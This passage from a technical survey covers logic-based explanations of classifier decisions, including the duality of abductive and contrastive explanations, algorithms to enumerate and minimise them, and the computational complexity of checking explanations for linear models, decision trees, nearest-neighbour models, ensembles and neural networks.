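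For instance, let φ = (u1 and u2) or (w1 and w2). The set {a1, a2} is sufficient, since setting u1 and u2 to true makes φ true for any values of w1 and w2. The set {a1, b2} encodes u1 = 1 and u2 = 0, and it is not sufficient because φ is then false when w1 = w2 = 0.

A shortest explanation can be hard to find because there are so many candidate sets. With 30 features, there are 142,506 sets of five, and a naive search may have to check all of them, while the deletion algorithm finds a subset-minimal explanation with 30 checks. Finding a shortest explanation can be hard even when each check is fast, as with decision trees. Cooper and Marques-Silva cite this difference in complexity as the reason to look for subset-minimal explanations instead of shortest ones.

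### Contrastive explanations and duality

A contrastive explanation for an instance x is a subset-minimal set of features that can be changed to give x a different class while all the others stay fixed, so no smaller subset of them is enough. The rejected applicant (1,0,1,0) has two contrastive explanations, {f2} and {f4}, because having either savings or collateral would have been enough for approval. These are more useful to the applicant than the abductive explanation {f2, f4}, which means that the lack of both guaranteed the rejection.

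For the approved applicant (1,1,1,1), a change has to break both routes to approval. The two families are:

- abductive explanations: {f1, f2} and {f3, f4}
- contrastive explanations: {f1, f3}, {f1, f4}, {f2, f3} and {f2, f4}

Each abductive explanation of a decision shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, which makes it a hitting set of the contrastive explanations. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

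One direction follows from showing that a set S is sufficient exactly when it hits every contrastive explanation:

- If S misses some contrastive explanation Y, then all the features in Y are free to vary while S stays fixed. Some change to them alters the decision, so S is not sufficient.
- If S is not sufficient, it has a counterexample. The features on which the counterexample differs from x can change the decision, so they include a contrastive explanation, and S misses it because the counterexample agrees with x on S.

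The minimal sufficient sets are therefore the minimal hitting sets. The argument in the other direction is similar.

Ignatiev and colleagues derive the result from Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on fault diagnosis. The constraints "f1 = 1", "f2 = 1" and so on contradict the requirement that the class be different from κ(x). An abductive explanation is a minimal subset of these constraints that still contradicts the requirement, and a contrastive explanation is a minimal subset whose removal resolves the contradiction. Algorithms for inconsistent constraints can therefore find both kinds of explanation.

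The duality covers only contrastive explanations that allow a change to any other class. If a lender can approve, reject or refer an application to a human, a rejected applicant may want to know what would lead specifically to approval. Ignatiev and colleagues adapt their algorithms to find such targeted explanations, but targeted explanations are not dual to the abductive ones.

If changing a feature f alone can alter the decision, then f is a contrastive explanation by itself, and every abductive explanation must contain it. This can be tested without a solver by running the classifier on each alternative value of f. In one experiment, Ignatiev and colleagues trained boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees, to distinguish real handwritten digits from digits generated by a neural network. For a real image of a 6, many pixels, including some at the edge, were each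 a contrastive explanation. The generated images often had a few grey pixels at the edge, which real images rarely have, and the classifier relied on this flaw.

### Listing all explanations

An applicant or auditor may want to see every explanation, not just the one that a particular order produces. MARCO, an algorithm designed for inconsistent constraints, finds both kinds together. It keeps a formula that describes which sets of features are still unexplored, and repeats these steps:

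1. Ask a SAT solver for an unexplored set. If there is none, stop.
2. Check whether the set is a sufficient reason.
3. If it is, shrink it to an abductive explanation by deletion. Then rule out all sets that contain this explanation.
4. If it is not, add features for as long as the set remains insufficient. The features left out form a contrastive explanation. Then rule out all sets that miss this explanation entirely.

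In the lender example, suppose the solver first proposes {f1, f3}. This set is not sufficient, but adding either f2 or f4 would make it sufficient, so {f2, f4} is a contrastive explanation. Every later proposal must then contain f2 or f4. If the next proposal is {f1, f2}, it is an abductive explanation, and no later proposal may contain both f1 and f2. Each round finds a new explanation, and after six rounds the solver finds no unexplored set left.

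Ignatiev and colleagues tested duality-based enumeration on boosted trees with 50 trees per class and a maximum depth of 3. They listed all explanations for every instance they considered from six public datasets. The table gives averages per instance.

| Dataset | Abductive | Contrastive | Oracle calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 1.8 | 2.0 | 15.8 | 0.1 |
| Compas | 2.5 | 4.6 | 27.3 | 0.1 |
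| Spambase | 8.1 | 10.6 | 75.2 | 2.9 |
| Adult | 9.4 | 11.9 | 88.4 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 16.4 | 21.1 | 157.4 | 1.0 |
| German | 59.2 | 66.8 | 748.2 | 16.9 |

This is roughly four to six calls per explanation on every dataset, so the number of calls depends mainly on the number of explanations. There were more contrastive explanations, but they were smaller. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) uses the same duality for decision lists, which are chains of if-then-else rules.

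### Using duality to find a smallest explanation

Abductive explanations are minimal hitting sets, so a smallest explanation is a hitting set with the fewest features possible. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that finding such a set is NP-hard, but that modern optimization solvers can do it in practice, often faster than a direct search for a smallest explanation. These solvers include MaxSAT solvers, which satisfy as many optional constraints as possible.

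An algorithm can find a smallest explanation without first computing all the contrastive explanations. It computes a smallest hitting set of those found so far and checks whether this set is sufficient. If it is not, the algorithm uses the counterexample to find a new contrastive explanation and tries again. If it is, the set is a smallest explanation, because every sufficient reason must hit all the contrastive explanations found so far and no smaller set does.

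For the lender, the search might go like this:

| Contrastive explanations found so far | Smallest hitting set | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| none | ∅ | no |
| {f1, f4} | {f1} | no |
| {f1, f4}, {f2, f3} | {f1, f3} | no |
| {f1, f4}, {f2, f3}, {f2, f4} | {f1, f2} | yes |

The algorithm stops after finding three of the four contrastive explanations. Stopping early does not avoid the worst-case difficulty of this Σ2-complete problem, because some classifiers may require exponentially many rounds.

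### How many explanations there can be

Listing all explanations can take exponential time because there can be so many. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, prove that a decision on n features can have on the order of 2ⁿ/√n abductive explanations. A majority vote has this many. Suppose a classifier with 30 binary features outputs 1 when at least 15 of them are 1. For the instance where every feature is 1, each set of 15 features is an abductive explanation, so there are 155,117,520 of them. They all have the same size, so they are all smallest explanations. No decision on 30 features can have more abductive explanations, because none of them contains another, and 155,117,520 is the largest possible number of such sets.

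One family can also be much larger than the other. Suppose the lender had 20 separate routes to approval, each requiring two features that no other route uses. An applicant with all 40 features would have 20 abductive explanations, one for each route. A contrastive explanation would have to break every route by changing one of its two features, so there would be 2²⁰, or about a million. In this case, a method that collects all the contrastive explanations before computing any hitting sets would do a lot of unnecessary work.

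*On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that an algorithm can list all the contrastive explanations for an input x to a decision tree in polynomial time. Each leaf with a different class from x gives one candidate, the set of features on which x departs from the path to that leaf, and the algorithm keeps the minimal candidates. So x can't have more contrastive explanations than the tree has leaves, although it may have exponentially many abductive ones.

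Computing one family is not straightforward even when the other is completely known. Michael Fredman and Leonid Khachiyan found an algorithm that lists all minimal hitting sets in quasi-polynomial time, slightly more than polynomial in the combined size of the two families. If the second family is exponentially large, writing it down still takes exponential time.

### Whether a feature occurs in any explanation

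An auditor may only want to know whether a sensitive feature, such as age or gender, appears in any abductive explanation of a decision, which is the feature relevancy problem. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) states that a feature occurs in some abductive explanation exactly when it occurs in some contrastive one. This follows from duality, because every feature in a minimal hitting set must belong to at least one of the sets being hit.

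Testing whether a feature occurs in at least one abductive explanation is hard, although testing whether it occurs in all of them is easy, as the digit experiment showed. Huang, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) show in *Solving Explainability Queries with Quantification* that the harder problem is in Σ2 whenever an NP oracle can check sufficiency. It is Σ2-hard even for formulas in disjunctive normal form, such as the lender's κ.

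Huang and colleagues found a way to prove that a feature t is relevant without listing all the explanations. It is enough to find one sufficient set S, not necessarily minimal, that stops being sufficient when t is removed. Every abductive explanation inside S must then contain t, since one without t would make S without t sufficient by monotonicity. For the lender, f1 is relevant because {f1, f2, f3} is sufficient but {f2, f3} is not.

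Their algorithm uses a SAT solver to propose sets that contain t, and each failed proposal restricts later ones. If a proposed set is not sufficient, later proposals must include at least one of the features it left out. If it is sufficient even without t, later proposals must leave out at least one of its other features. On random forests with 100 trees, trained on 18 datasets, the average time per dataset ranged from 0.1 to 6.9 seconds when the answer was yes and from 0.1 to 62 seconds when it was no. A "no" usually takes longer because the algorithm has to rule out every possible set. On a chess dataset, it took 285 rounds on average to answer "yes" and 11,261 to answer "no". Huang and colleagues also encoded the problem for general solvers that handle "there is" and "for all" directly. On one of the datasets, these solvers did not answer any of the attempted queries within the 20 minutes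 allowed for each.

A feature can be relevant to a decision without being decisive. The lender's f1 is relevant to the approval of (1,1,1,1), but f3 and f4 guarantee approval without it. A feature can also be irrelevant to one decision even though the classifier uses it for others. For example, f1 is irrelevant to the rejection of (1,0,1,0), because the only abductive explanation for that rejection is {f2, f4}.

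### Explanations not tied to one instance

Researchers use the term "global sufficient reason" for two things. Bassan and colleagues use it for a set of features that is sufficient for every instance, such as the lender's full set of four. Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2026), in *Explaining Classification Through Global Sufficient Reasons and its Complexity*, use it for a condition that guarantees one particular class for every instance that satisfies it. For the lender, "f1 = 1 and f2 = 1" guarantees approval.

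Bassan and colleagues prove that a classifier has only one subset-minimal global sufficient reason. Suppose that S and T are both global sufficient reasons, and that two instances x and y agree on the features that S and T share. Some instance z then agrees with x on S and with y on T. It has the same class as x because S is sufficient, and the same class as y because T is sufficient, so x and y have the same class. The shared features are therefore sufficient too, so S and T cannot be different minimal sets. The deletion algorithm returns this one minimal set regardless of the order in which it tries the features, and the set is also the smallest.

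A smallest global set contains exactly those features that, when changed alone, alter the class of at least one instance. This makes it easier to find for neural networks than a smallest explanation of one decision. To refute the claim that some global set has at most k features, it is enough to give k + 1 features and, for each, two instances that differ only on that feature and get different classes. Deciding whether such a set exists is therefore in co-NP, and Bassan and colleagues prove it co-NP-complete, while the same question for a single decision is Σ2-complete.

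For perceptrons, linear classifiers that compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, the global question is harder than the question about a single decision. Suppose three features have weights 10, 20 and 30, a fourth has weight 1, and the classifier outputs 1 when the sum is at least 31. The fourth feature matters because the others can add up to exactly 30. If the threshold were 26, it would never matter, because the others can't add up to 25. With many features, checking whether one matters becomes a version of subset-sum, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some numbers in a list add up to a given total. For a single decision, the values in x are known and the problem takes polynomial time.

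Calautti and colleagues allow conditions that compare features with each other as well as with 0 and 1. For example, "f1 = f2, f3 = f4 and f1 ≠ f3" guarantees approval, because one of the two pairs must be all 1s. They prefer conditions that cover as many instances as possible, and define this in two ways. A condition is maximal by inclusion if no other sufficient condition covers all the same instances and more, and maximal by number if no other sufficient condition covers more instances. The equality condition covers only (1,1,0,0) and (0,0,1,1), but it is maximal by inclusion because any broader condition would also cover a rejected applicant. It is not maximal by number, because "f1 = 1 and f2 = 1" covers four instances.

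The table compares the two notions for perceptrons, decision diagrams that test each feature at most once on any path, and ReLU networks. An algorithm that runs in logarithmic space needs very little memory and always runs in polynomial time.

| Problem | Perceptrons | Decision diagrams | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this feature set sufficient for every instance? | co-NP-complete | polynomial | co-NP-complete |
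| Is there such a set with at most k features? | co-NP-complete | polynomial | co-NP-complete |
| Does this condition guarantee the class? | logarithmic space | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
| Is it also maximal by inclusion? | in co-NP | Π2-complete | Π2-complete |
| Is it also maximal by number? | logarithmic space | in Π2 | in Π2, NP-hard and co-NP-hard |

The order of difficulty reverses here, with conditions easier to check on perceptrons than on decision diagrams. On a perceptron, the worst case comes from giving each free feature the value that pushes the sum towards the other class. Two features that must be equal act as one feature with the combined weight. In a decision diagram, equalities make checking harder. To show this, Calautti and colleagues take a formula, replace each occurrence of a variable with a separate feature, and build a small diagram for the result. A condition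 that forces all copies of a variable to be equal then restores the original formula, so checking whether the condition guarantees class 0 amounts to checking whether the formula is unsatisfiable.

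## Classifiers whose explanations can be checked in polynomial time

Checking an explanation is co-NP-complete when the classifier may be any polynomial-time function, but many common classifiers have a structure that allows the check to run in polynomial time. Cooper and Marques-Silva found a criterion that identifies these families of classifiers.

### The tautology criterion

A family of classifiers is closed under fixing features if replacing a feature with a constant always gives another member of the family. Linear classifiers have this property. For example, setting x2 = 1 in 2x1 + x2 > 2 gives 2x1 > 1. For any closed family, the following two statements are equivalent:

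- A polynomial-time algorithm can find an abductive explanation of any positive decision.
- A polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a member of the family is a tautology, meaning that it gives the positive class on every instance.

If we have a fast tautology test for a family of classifiers, we can use it to check whether a set S of features is sufficient for an instance x. We fix the features in S to their values in x, which gives a new classifier on the remaining features. The new classifier is still in the family, so the test applies to it. Its instances correspond to the completions of S, so S is sufficient exactly when the new classifier is a tautology. The deletion algorithm then uses n such tests to find an abductive explanation.

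Conversely, suppose we have a fast algorithm for finding explanations and want to know whether κ is a tautology. We run κ on any instance. If the result is negative, κ is not a tautology. If it is positive, we use the algorithm to find an abductive explanation. When κ is a tautology, the empty set is sufficient, and no other sufficient set is minimal because every other set contains the empty set. The algorithm therefore returns the empty set exactly when κ is a tautology.

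The first half of the proof needs the family to be closed. The classifiers κ(v, z) = φ(v) ∧ z from the hardness proof, where φ is now any formula, form a family that isn't closed, because setting z = 1 leaves φ itself. The tautology test is trivial for this family, since every classifier in it gives class 0 when z = 0. But {z} is an abductive explanation of a positive decision exactly when φ is a tautology, which is hard to decide.

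For negative decisions, the criterion is the same except that the test is whether a classifier is negative on every instance. Cooper and Marques-Silva also show that finding a contrastive explanation takes polynomial time in exactly the same cases as finding an abductive one.

### Linear classifiers

Many classifiers compute a score f(x) and output the positive class if f(x) exceeds a threshold t. Such a classifier is a tautology exactly when the minimum of f is greater than t. Checking an explanation of a positive decision therefore means finding the lowest score among the completions and comparing it with t.

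Each free feature contributes independently to a linear classifier's score, so setting each one to the value that lowers the score most gives the worst case. For example, under the rule 4x1 + 3x2 − 2x3 + x4 > 2, the instance (1,1,0,1) scores 8.

| Fixed features | Worst completion | Worst score | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {x1} | (1,0,1,0) | 4 − 2 = 2 | no |
| {x1, x2} | (1,1,1,0) | 4 + 3 − 2 = 5 | yes |

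A smallest explanation is also easy to find. With no features fixed, the worst score is −2. Fixing x1, x2, x3 or x4 raises it by 4, 3, 2 or 1 respectively, whatever else is fixed. Barceló and colleagues show that fixing features in decreasing order of this gain until the worst score passes the threshold gives a smallest explanation. In the example, that explanation consists of x1 and x2.

Some tasks remain hard even for linear classifiers. A lender might want to show an applicant two explanations that have little in common, but Cooper and Marques-Silva prove that finding two abductive explanations that differ on at least m features is NP-hard, even with binary features. The task can encode the partition problem, which asks whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. They add that partition is one of the easiest NP-hard problems to solve in practice, so a usable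 algorithm may still exist.

### Monotone and submodular scores

A score is monotone if raising a feature's value never lowers the score. An explanation of a positive decision can then be checked by setting every free feature to its lowest value and running the classifier once. For a negative decision, the free features are set to their highest values. This works for any monotone classifier, including a black box or a neural network constrained to be monotone. Finding an abductive explanation takes at most one run per feature.

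Submodular scores allow features to interact. A function f is submodular if, for all instances x and y,

f(x) + f(y) ≥ f(min(x, y)) + f(max(x, y)).

Here, min(x, y) is the instance with the lower of the two values for each feature, and max(x, y) is the one with the higher. Cooper and Marques-Silva give the example of a bank that scores a couple's two salaries as the larger one plus a fraction of the smaller one. If the fraction is ½, salaries of 40 and 30 score 55 together but 40 and 30 separately. The bank may also add points if the older partner has reached some minimum age and if the younger one is below some maximum. The total is still submodular but no longer monotone, because the couple can gain or lose points as they get older.

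Minimizing a submodular function over finite domains takes polynomial time, but maximizing one is NP-hard. Positive decisions are therefore easy to explain and negative ones are hard. For example, suppose the score is the number of feature pairs on a given list whose two values differ. Finding the lowest score with some features fixed is a minimum cut problem, which has fast algorithms, while finding the highest score is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard.

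Cooper and Marques-Silva also prove a dichotomy for scores that are sums of small functions, each from a fixed finite list closed under fixing features. For every such list, finding an abductive explanation either takes polynomial time or is NP-hard. This isn't obvious, because if P ≠ NP, some problems in NP are neither in P nor NP-complete.

### Decision trees

For a decision tree, the set is sufficient exactly when every leaf whose path does not contradict the fixed values has the same class as x. The table shows this check on a tree for the lender's κ = (f1 and f2) or (f3 and f4), with x = (1,1,1,1).

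| Path to the leaf | Class | With f1 = f2 = 1 | With f1 = f3 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 = 1, f2 = 1 | 1 | remains | remains |
| f1 = 1, f2 = 0, f3 = 1, f4 = 1 | 1 | | remains |
| f1 = 1, f2 = 0, f3 = 1, f4 = 0 | **0** | | **remains** |
| f1 = 1, f2 = 0, f3 = 0 | 0 | | |
| f1 = 0, f3 = 1, f4 = 1 | 1 | | |
| f1 = 0, f3 = 1, f4 = 0 | 0 | | |
| f1 = 0, f3 = 0 | 0 | | |

For {f1, f2}, only an approving leaf remains, so the set is sufficient. For {f1, f3}, one rejecting leaf remains, and its path gives the counterexample (1,0,1,0).

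People often explain a tree's decision by reading out the path, but the path can contain features that the decision doesn't need. The applicant (1,0,1,1) follows the second path in the table, which tests all four features, although {f3, f4} is sufficient. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) reports that the number of redundant features on a path can be arbitrarily large. The path also depends on how the tree is laid out. If the lender's tree tested f3 and f4 first, the same applicant would get a path with only those two features. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) points out that sufficient reasons, by contrast, are the same for any two trees that compute the same function.

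They timed a Python implementation on a laptop, using trees built so that a single decision has an enormous number of abductive explanations.

| Nodes | Features | Abductive explanations | One check | Finding one explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,203 | 401 | at least 2²⁰⁰ | 0.005 s | 1.7 s |
| 3,003 | 1,001 | at least 2⁵⁰⁰ | 0.03 s | 27 s |
| 6,003 | 2,001 | at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.13 s | 225 s |

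### Compiled diagrams and circuits

A binary decision diagram is like a decision tree except that branches can merge, so it can be much smaller than an equivalent tree. In a free diagram, no path tests the same feature twice. An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) is a free diagram in which all paths test the features in the same order.

An algorithm can check a set on a free diagram by deleting the branches that contradict the fixed values and searching for a leaf of the other class that is still reachable from the root. This takes time proportional to the size of the diagram. If a path could test a feature twice, it might take the "yes" branch once and the "no" branch later, so a reachable leaf might not correspond to any instance.

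A more general format is d-DNNF (deterministic decomposable negation normal form), a circuit of "and" and "or" gates with negation only on the features. The inputs of an "and" gate never share a feature, and the inputs of an "or" gate are never true together. These two conditions make it easy to count satisfying assignments by multiplying the counts at an "and" gate and adding them at an "or" gate, after adjusting for features missing from an input.

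An instance can satisfy both approval conditions in the lender's formula at once, so we have to rewrite the formula as "(f1 and f2) or (not (f1 and f2) and f3 and f4)". The first part covers 1 × 4 = 4 instances and the second covers 3 × 1 = 3, which gives the seven approved instances. With f1 = f3 = 1 fixed, the two parts cover 2 and 1 completions, or three of the four possible, so {f1, f3} is not sufficient.

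These checks are fast relative to the size of the diagram or circuit, but compiling a classifier into one of these formats can take exponential time and space. Compilation is therefore most useful when a lender has to explain many decisions of the same classifier, because the lender only has to compile it once.

### DNF classifiers

For a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), such as the lender's κ, a set is sufficient for a negative decision exactly when its values make every term false. A single pass through the formula can check this.

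Fixing values that make one term true is enough to guarantee a positive decision, but it isn't necessary. For example, for the classifier (f1 and f2) or (not f1 and f3) and the instance (1,1,1), the set {f2, f3} is sufficient even though f2 = f3 = 1 doesn't make either term true by itself, because the first term is true when f1 is 1 and the second is true when f1 is 0. With many terms, deciding whether at least one is true whatever values the free features take is the tautology problem for DNF formulas, which is co-NP-complete.

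Decision trees avoid this asymmetry because they describe both classes explicitly. The paths to the positive leaves form a DNF formula for the classifier, and the paths to the negative leaves form one for its negation. Decision lists can express any DNF formula. For example, the lender's formula becomes "if f1 and f2, approve; else if f3 and f4, approve; else reject". Explanations of positive decisions can therefore be as hard to check for decision lists as for DNF formulas. Swapping the two outcomes makes explanations of negative decisions hard to check instead, so neither class is easy for decision lists in general. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* likewise finds that some explanations are infeasible to compute even for models usually called interpretable.

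### Nearest neighbours

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and gives each new instance the majority class of the k closest examples. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2026) shows that how hard it is to check an explanation depends on k and on the distance measure.

With Euclidean distance, the points closer to example a than to example b lie on one side of a flat boundary, so a linear inequality describes them. Each class's region is therefore a union of polyhedra, and there are polynomially many of them if k is fixed. Fixing the features in S restricts the inputs to a flat slice of the space, and linear programming can decide whether this slice meets a polyhedron of the other class.

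The Hamming distance counts the features on which two instances differ. For k = 1, we can test whether S is sufficient by going through the training examples of the other class. For each one, we keep the features in S fixed and copy the rest from that example. If none of these completions changes the decision, no other completion does, so S is sufficient. For example, suppose the training data consist of an approved applicant (1,1,1,0) and a rejected one (0,0,0,0), and x = (1,1,1,1). To test {f1}, we copy the other features from the rejected applicant, which gives (1,0,0,0). This is closer to the rejected applicant, so {f1} isn't sufficient. For {f1, f2}, we get (1,1,0,0), which is closer to the approved one, so {f1, f2} is sufficient. The same method works for the sum of absolute differences between real-valued features.

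For k = 3 or more, the check is co-NP-complete with either of these distances. With the sum of absolute differences, the proof for k = 3 uses the partition problem. Given positive numbers v1, …, vn, place one approved example at (0, …, 0), another at (2v1, …, 2vn), and two rejected examples at the midpoint (v1, …, vn). Since there are four examples, the three nearest neighbours are all except the farthest. An instance is approved only if the midpoint is at least as far away as both approved examples, with ties going in the applicant's favour. An instance has the best chance of approval when each feature i is either 0 or 2vi, and it is then approved only if the numbers vi for the features set to 0 have the same sum as those for the features set to 2vi. So the empty set is a sufficient reason for rejecting (0, …, 0) exactly when the numbers cannot be split into two groups with equal sums.

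### When the smallest explanation is still hard

When checking is fast, an abductive explanation is easy to find, but a smallest one may still be hard to find. Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that deciding whether a decision tree has a sufficient reason with at most k features is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a program can check a proposed set of features in polynomial time.

Finding a smallest explanation for a decision tree's output is NP-hard, as a reduction from the vertex cover problem shows. That problem is to find the fewest points in a network that touch every link. The reduction turns each point into a feature and adds a switch feature for each link. The tree tests the switches one after another. At the first switch that is 0, it tests the two ends of that link and outputs class 0 if both are 0. In all other cases it outputs class 1.

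The instance to explain has the value 1 for every feature, so its class is 1. The class changes only if some link's switch and both of the link's ends are set to 0, so a sufficient reason must contain the switch or one of the ends for every link. Replacing a switch with one of its link's ends never makes the set larger, so a smallest explanation has exactly as many features as a smallest vertex cover. If the links are a–b and b–c, the smallest explanation is {b}, but {a, c} is also subset-minimal.

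The tree tests features in a consistent order, so it is also a small OBDD, and the problem is therefore NP-complete for OBDDs too. It is also NP-complete for monotone classifiers. If a classifier accepts exactly when every edge of a graph has an endpoint with value 1, the sufficient reasons for the all-1 instance are the graph's vertex covers. For nearest neighbours, Barceló and colleagues use a similar reduction to prove that finding a smallest explanation is NP-hard even when k = 1. Still, their solvers handled such problems for k = 1 in under two minutes on datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of examples.

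### Combining simple models

An ensemble combines several models by a weighted or unweighted vote. Checking an explanation takes polynomial time for one decision tree or one linear classifier, but is co-NP-complete for ensembles of either. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) ask whether the hardness comes from the number of models or from their size.

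The time needed to check an explanation of a tree ensemble depends on the number of trees. Every instance reaches one leaf in each tree, so an algorithm can try every way of choosing one leaf per tree. It discards combinations whose paths contradict each other or the values fixed by the explanation, and adds up the votes for the rest. Any remaining combination that gives a different class yields a counterexample. With k trees of at most m leaves each, there are at most mᵏ combinations, which is polynomial if k is fixed. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations, but a hundred trees with eight leaves each have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Bassan and colleagues also show that, under a standard assumption in parameterized complexity, no algorithm can remove k from the exponent when the trees may be of any size.

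Limiting the size of the trees doesn't help if there can be arbitrarily many of them. A DNF formula with three literals per term can be converted into a forest of trees with at most four leaves each, and the tautology problem is co-NP-complete for such formulas.

The check is already hard for an ensemble of two linear models. Take a list of positive numbers a1, …, an and a positive target T, and let s be the sum of the numbers whose features are 1. The first model votes for class 1 if s ≥ T, and the second votes for class 1 if s ≤ T. The ensemble outputs class 1 only if both models vote for it, which happens exactly when s = T. The all-0 instance is in class 0, and the empty set explains this decision exactly when no selection of the numbers adds up to T. For the numbers 3, 5 and 9 with T = 10, no selection works, so the empty set explains the decision. With T = 12, selecting 3 and 9 gives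 the counterexample (1,0,1).

This kind of hardness arises only when the weights are large. If all weights are small integers, an algorithm can process the features one at a time and keep a table of the pairs of scores the two models can reach. The table stays small, so the check is fast. Two linear models with weights rounded to a few digits may therefore be easy to explain in practice.

Bassan and colleagues recommend using a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones when explanations matter. But a polynomial bound for a fixed number of trees doesn't guarantee a practical algorithm, since ten trees with 1,000 leaves each can have up to 10³⁰ combinations of leaves. The check can still be fast when there are many combinations, because solvers don't try them one by one. Ignatiev and colleagues listed all explanations within seconds for boosted trees with 50 trees per class.

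### Additive models

A generalized additive model computes a separate function of each feature and adds up the results:

score = β0 + β1 f1(x1) + … + βn fn(xn)

Linear classifiers are additive models in which every function is a straight line. For any additive model, as for a linear classifier, the worst case is found by minimizing each free feature's contribution separately. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that the difficulty of checking an explanation therefore depends on how easy the individual functions are to minimize.

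If each feature has only a few possible values, an algorithm can try every value, whatever the functions are. For splines, which consist of polynomial pieces, an algorithm can use calculus to find the minimum of each piece. In both cases, checking a set and finding a smallest explanation take polynomial time.

The check becomes co-NP-hard if the functions are neural networks and the features can take a huge range of values, even though each network has only one input. A 64-bit integer can encode 64 yes/no variables, and a network can unpack them and evaluate a formula. Minimizing the network's output can then be as hard as satisfiability.

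Bassan and colleagues report the same hardness when the functions are ensembles of boosted trees. The hardness must depend on how the trees use their input, because if they only compare a number with thresholds, their sum is a step function, and an algorithm can find its minimum by evaluating each step once.

### The families compared

The table shows the complexity of checking whether a given set of features is sufficient and of deciding whether there is a sufficient reason of at most a given size. Finding an abductive explanation takes polynomial time wherever the check does. If checking the empty set is hard, the second problem is hard too, because with a size limit of zero it amounts to checking whether the empty set is sufficient.

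| Classifier | Check a set | Is there a set of at most this size? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | polynomial | polynomial |
| Additive, with splines or few values per feature | polynomial | polynomial |
| Decision tree, OBDD or d-DNNF | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Monotone | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Submodular score, positive decision | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Submodular score, negative decision | co-NP-complete | co-NP-hard |
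| DNF, negative decision | polynomial | NP-complete |
| DNF, positive decision | co-NP-complete | Σ2-complete |
| Nearest neighbours, Euclidean, fixed k | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Nearest neighbour, Hamming, k = 1 | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Nearest neighbours, Hamming, fixed k ≥ 3 | co-NP-complete | Σ2-complete |
| Fixed number of trees | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Any number of trees | co-NP-complete | Σ2-complete |
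| Two linear models | co-NP-complete | co-NP-hard |
| Five linear models | co-NP-complete | Σ2-complete |
| Additive, with neural networks and large domains | co-NP-hard | co-NP-hard |
| Neural network | co-NP-complete | Σ2-complete |

### Complexity as a measure of interpretability

People often call linear models and decision trees more interpretable than neural networks without defining the term. Barceló and colleagues proposed defining it by the complexity of answering a question about a model's decisions, such as whether a set of features is sufficient. One class of models is strictly more c-interpretable ("computationally interpretable") than another for a given question if answering it falls in a strictly lower complexity class. They compared three types of model on four questions. **#P** is the class of counting problems corresponding to NP, and it includes counting the assignments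 that satisfy a formula.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can at most k changes alter the decision? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is this set sufficient? | polynomial | polynomial | co-NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ2-complete |
| How many completions are positive? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

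Under standard assumptions, every question is easier to answer for decision trees than for neural networks, and every question except counting is easier for linear models than for neural networks. This agrees with popular opinion. But neither trees nor linear models are better overall, since finding a smallest explanation is easier for linear models and counting is easier for trees.

Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that most definitions of interpretability refer to human judgement and that their own ranking depends on which questions one asks. They don't claim to have found the right definition. The ranking also depends on which inputs count. *Hard to Explain* (2024) restates the questions with an indicator of which inputs belong to the relevant context, so unrealistic inputs need not affect the answer.

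Leo Breiman, who invented random forests, gave decision trees an "A+" for interpretability in 2001. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev object more broadly to the idea that some models are inherently interpretable. They argue that interpretability has no rigorous definition and is unlikely to get one, and that even an optimal tree needs explaining because its paths can contain redundant features. This is a good argument against using the path itself as an explanation, but a weaker one against c-interpretability, which measures how hard it is for a computer to find an explanation, because a computer can quickly remove the redundant features from a path.

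A more serious problem is that complexity classes apply to families of models, while people want to understand a particular model. Nobody could understand the tree with 6,003 nodes as a whole, although explanations are easy to check for its family. Explanations are hard to check for the family of neural networks, but a table of 32 rows completely describes a network with five binary inputs. The measure also doesn't distinguish a single neural network from an ensemble of a hundred. Bassan and colleagues prove that no question falls in different complexity classes for single networks and ensembles, because a single larger network can compute the same function as the ensemble.

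*Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022) proposes a measure that applies to individual models. Its "decision complexity" is the number of nodes in a tree, the total number of nodes in a forest, or, for a linear model, the number of features plus any constant term. This size measure distinguishes a small tree from a huge one, and it is a better guide than computational complexity to whether a person can read the model. It is a worse guide to how hard it is for a computer to explain the model's decisions. By a similar count, two linear models together would be only twice as complex as one, although checking an explanation goes from polynomial time to co-NP-complete.

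## Solvers for random forests and boosted trees

Checking an explanation takes polynomial time for a single tree or a fixed number of trees, but it is co-NP-complete for ensembles when the number of trees is unbounded. People who need formal explanations of random forests and boosted trees therefore translate each check into a query for a general-purpose solver. For forests of a hundred trees, the solver often finishes in well under a second.

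### From a check to a query

The query combines three groups of constraints:

1. how each tree votes on an arbitrary instance
2. the values of the candidate features, fixed as in x
3. the requirement that the ensemble outputs a different class from κ(x)

Any solution completes the candidate set in a way that gives a different class, so it is a counterexample. If the solver proves that no solution exists, it reports "unsatisfiable", and the candidate is a sufficient reason.

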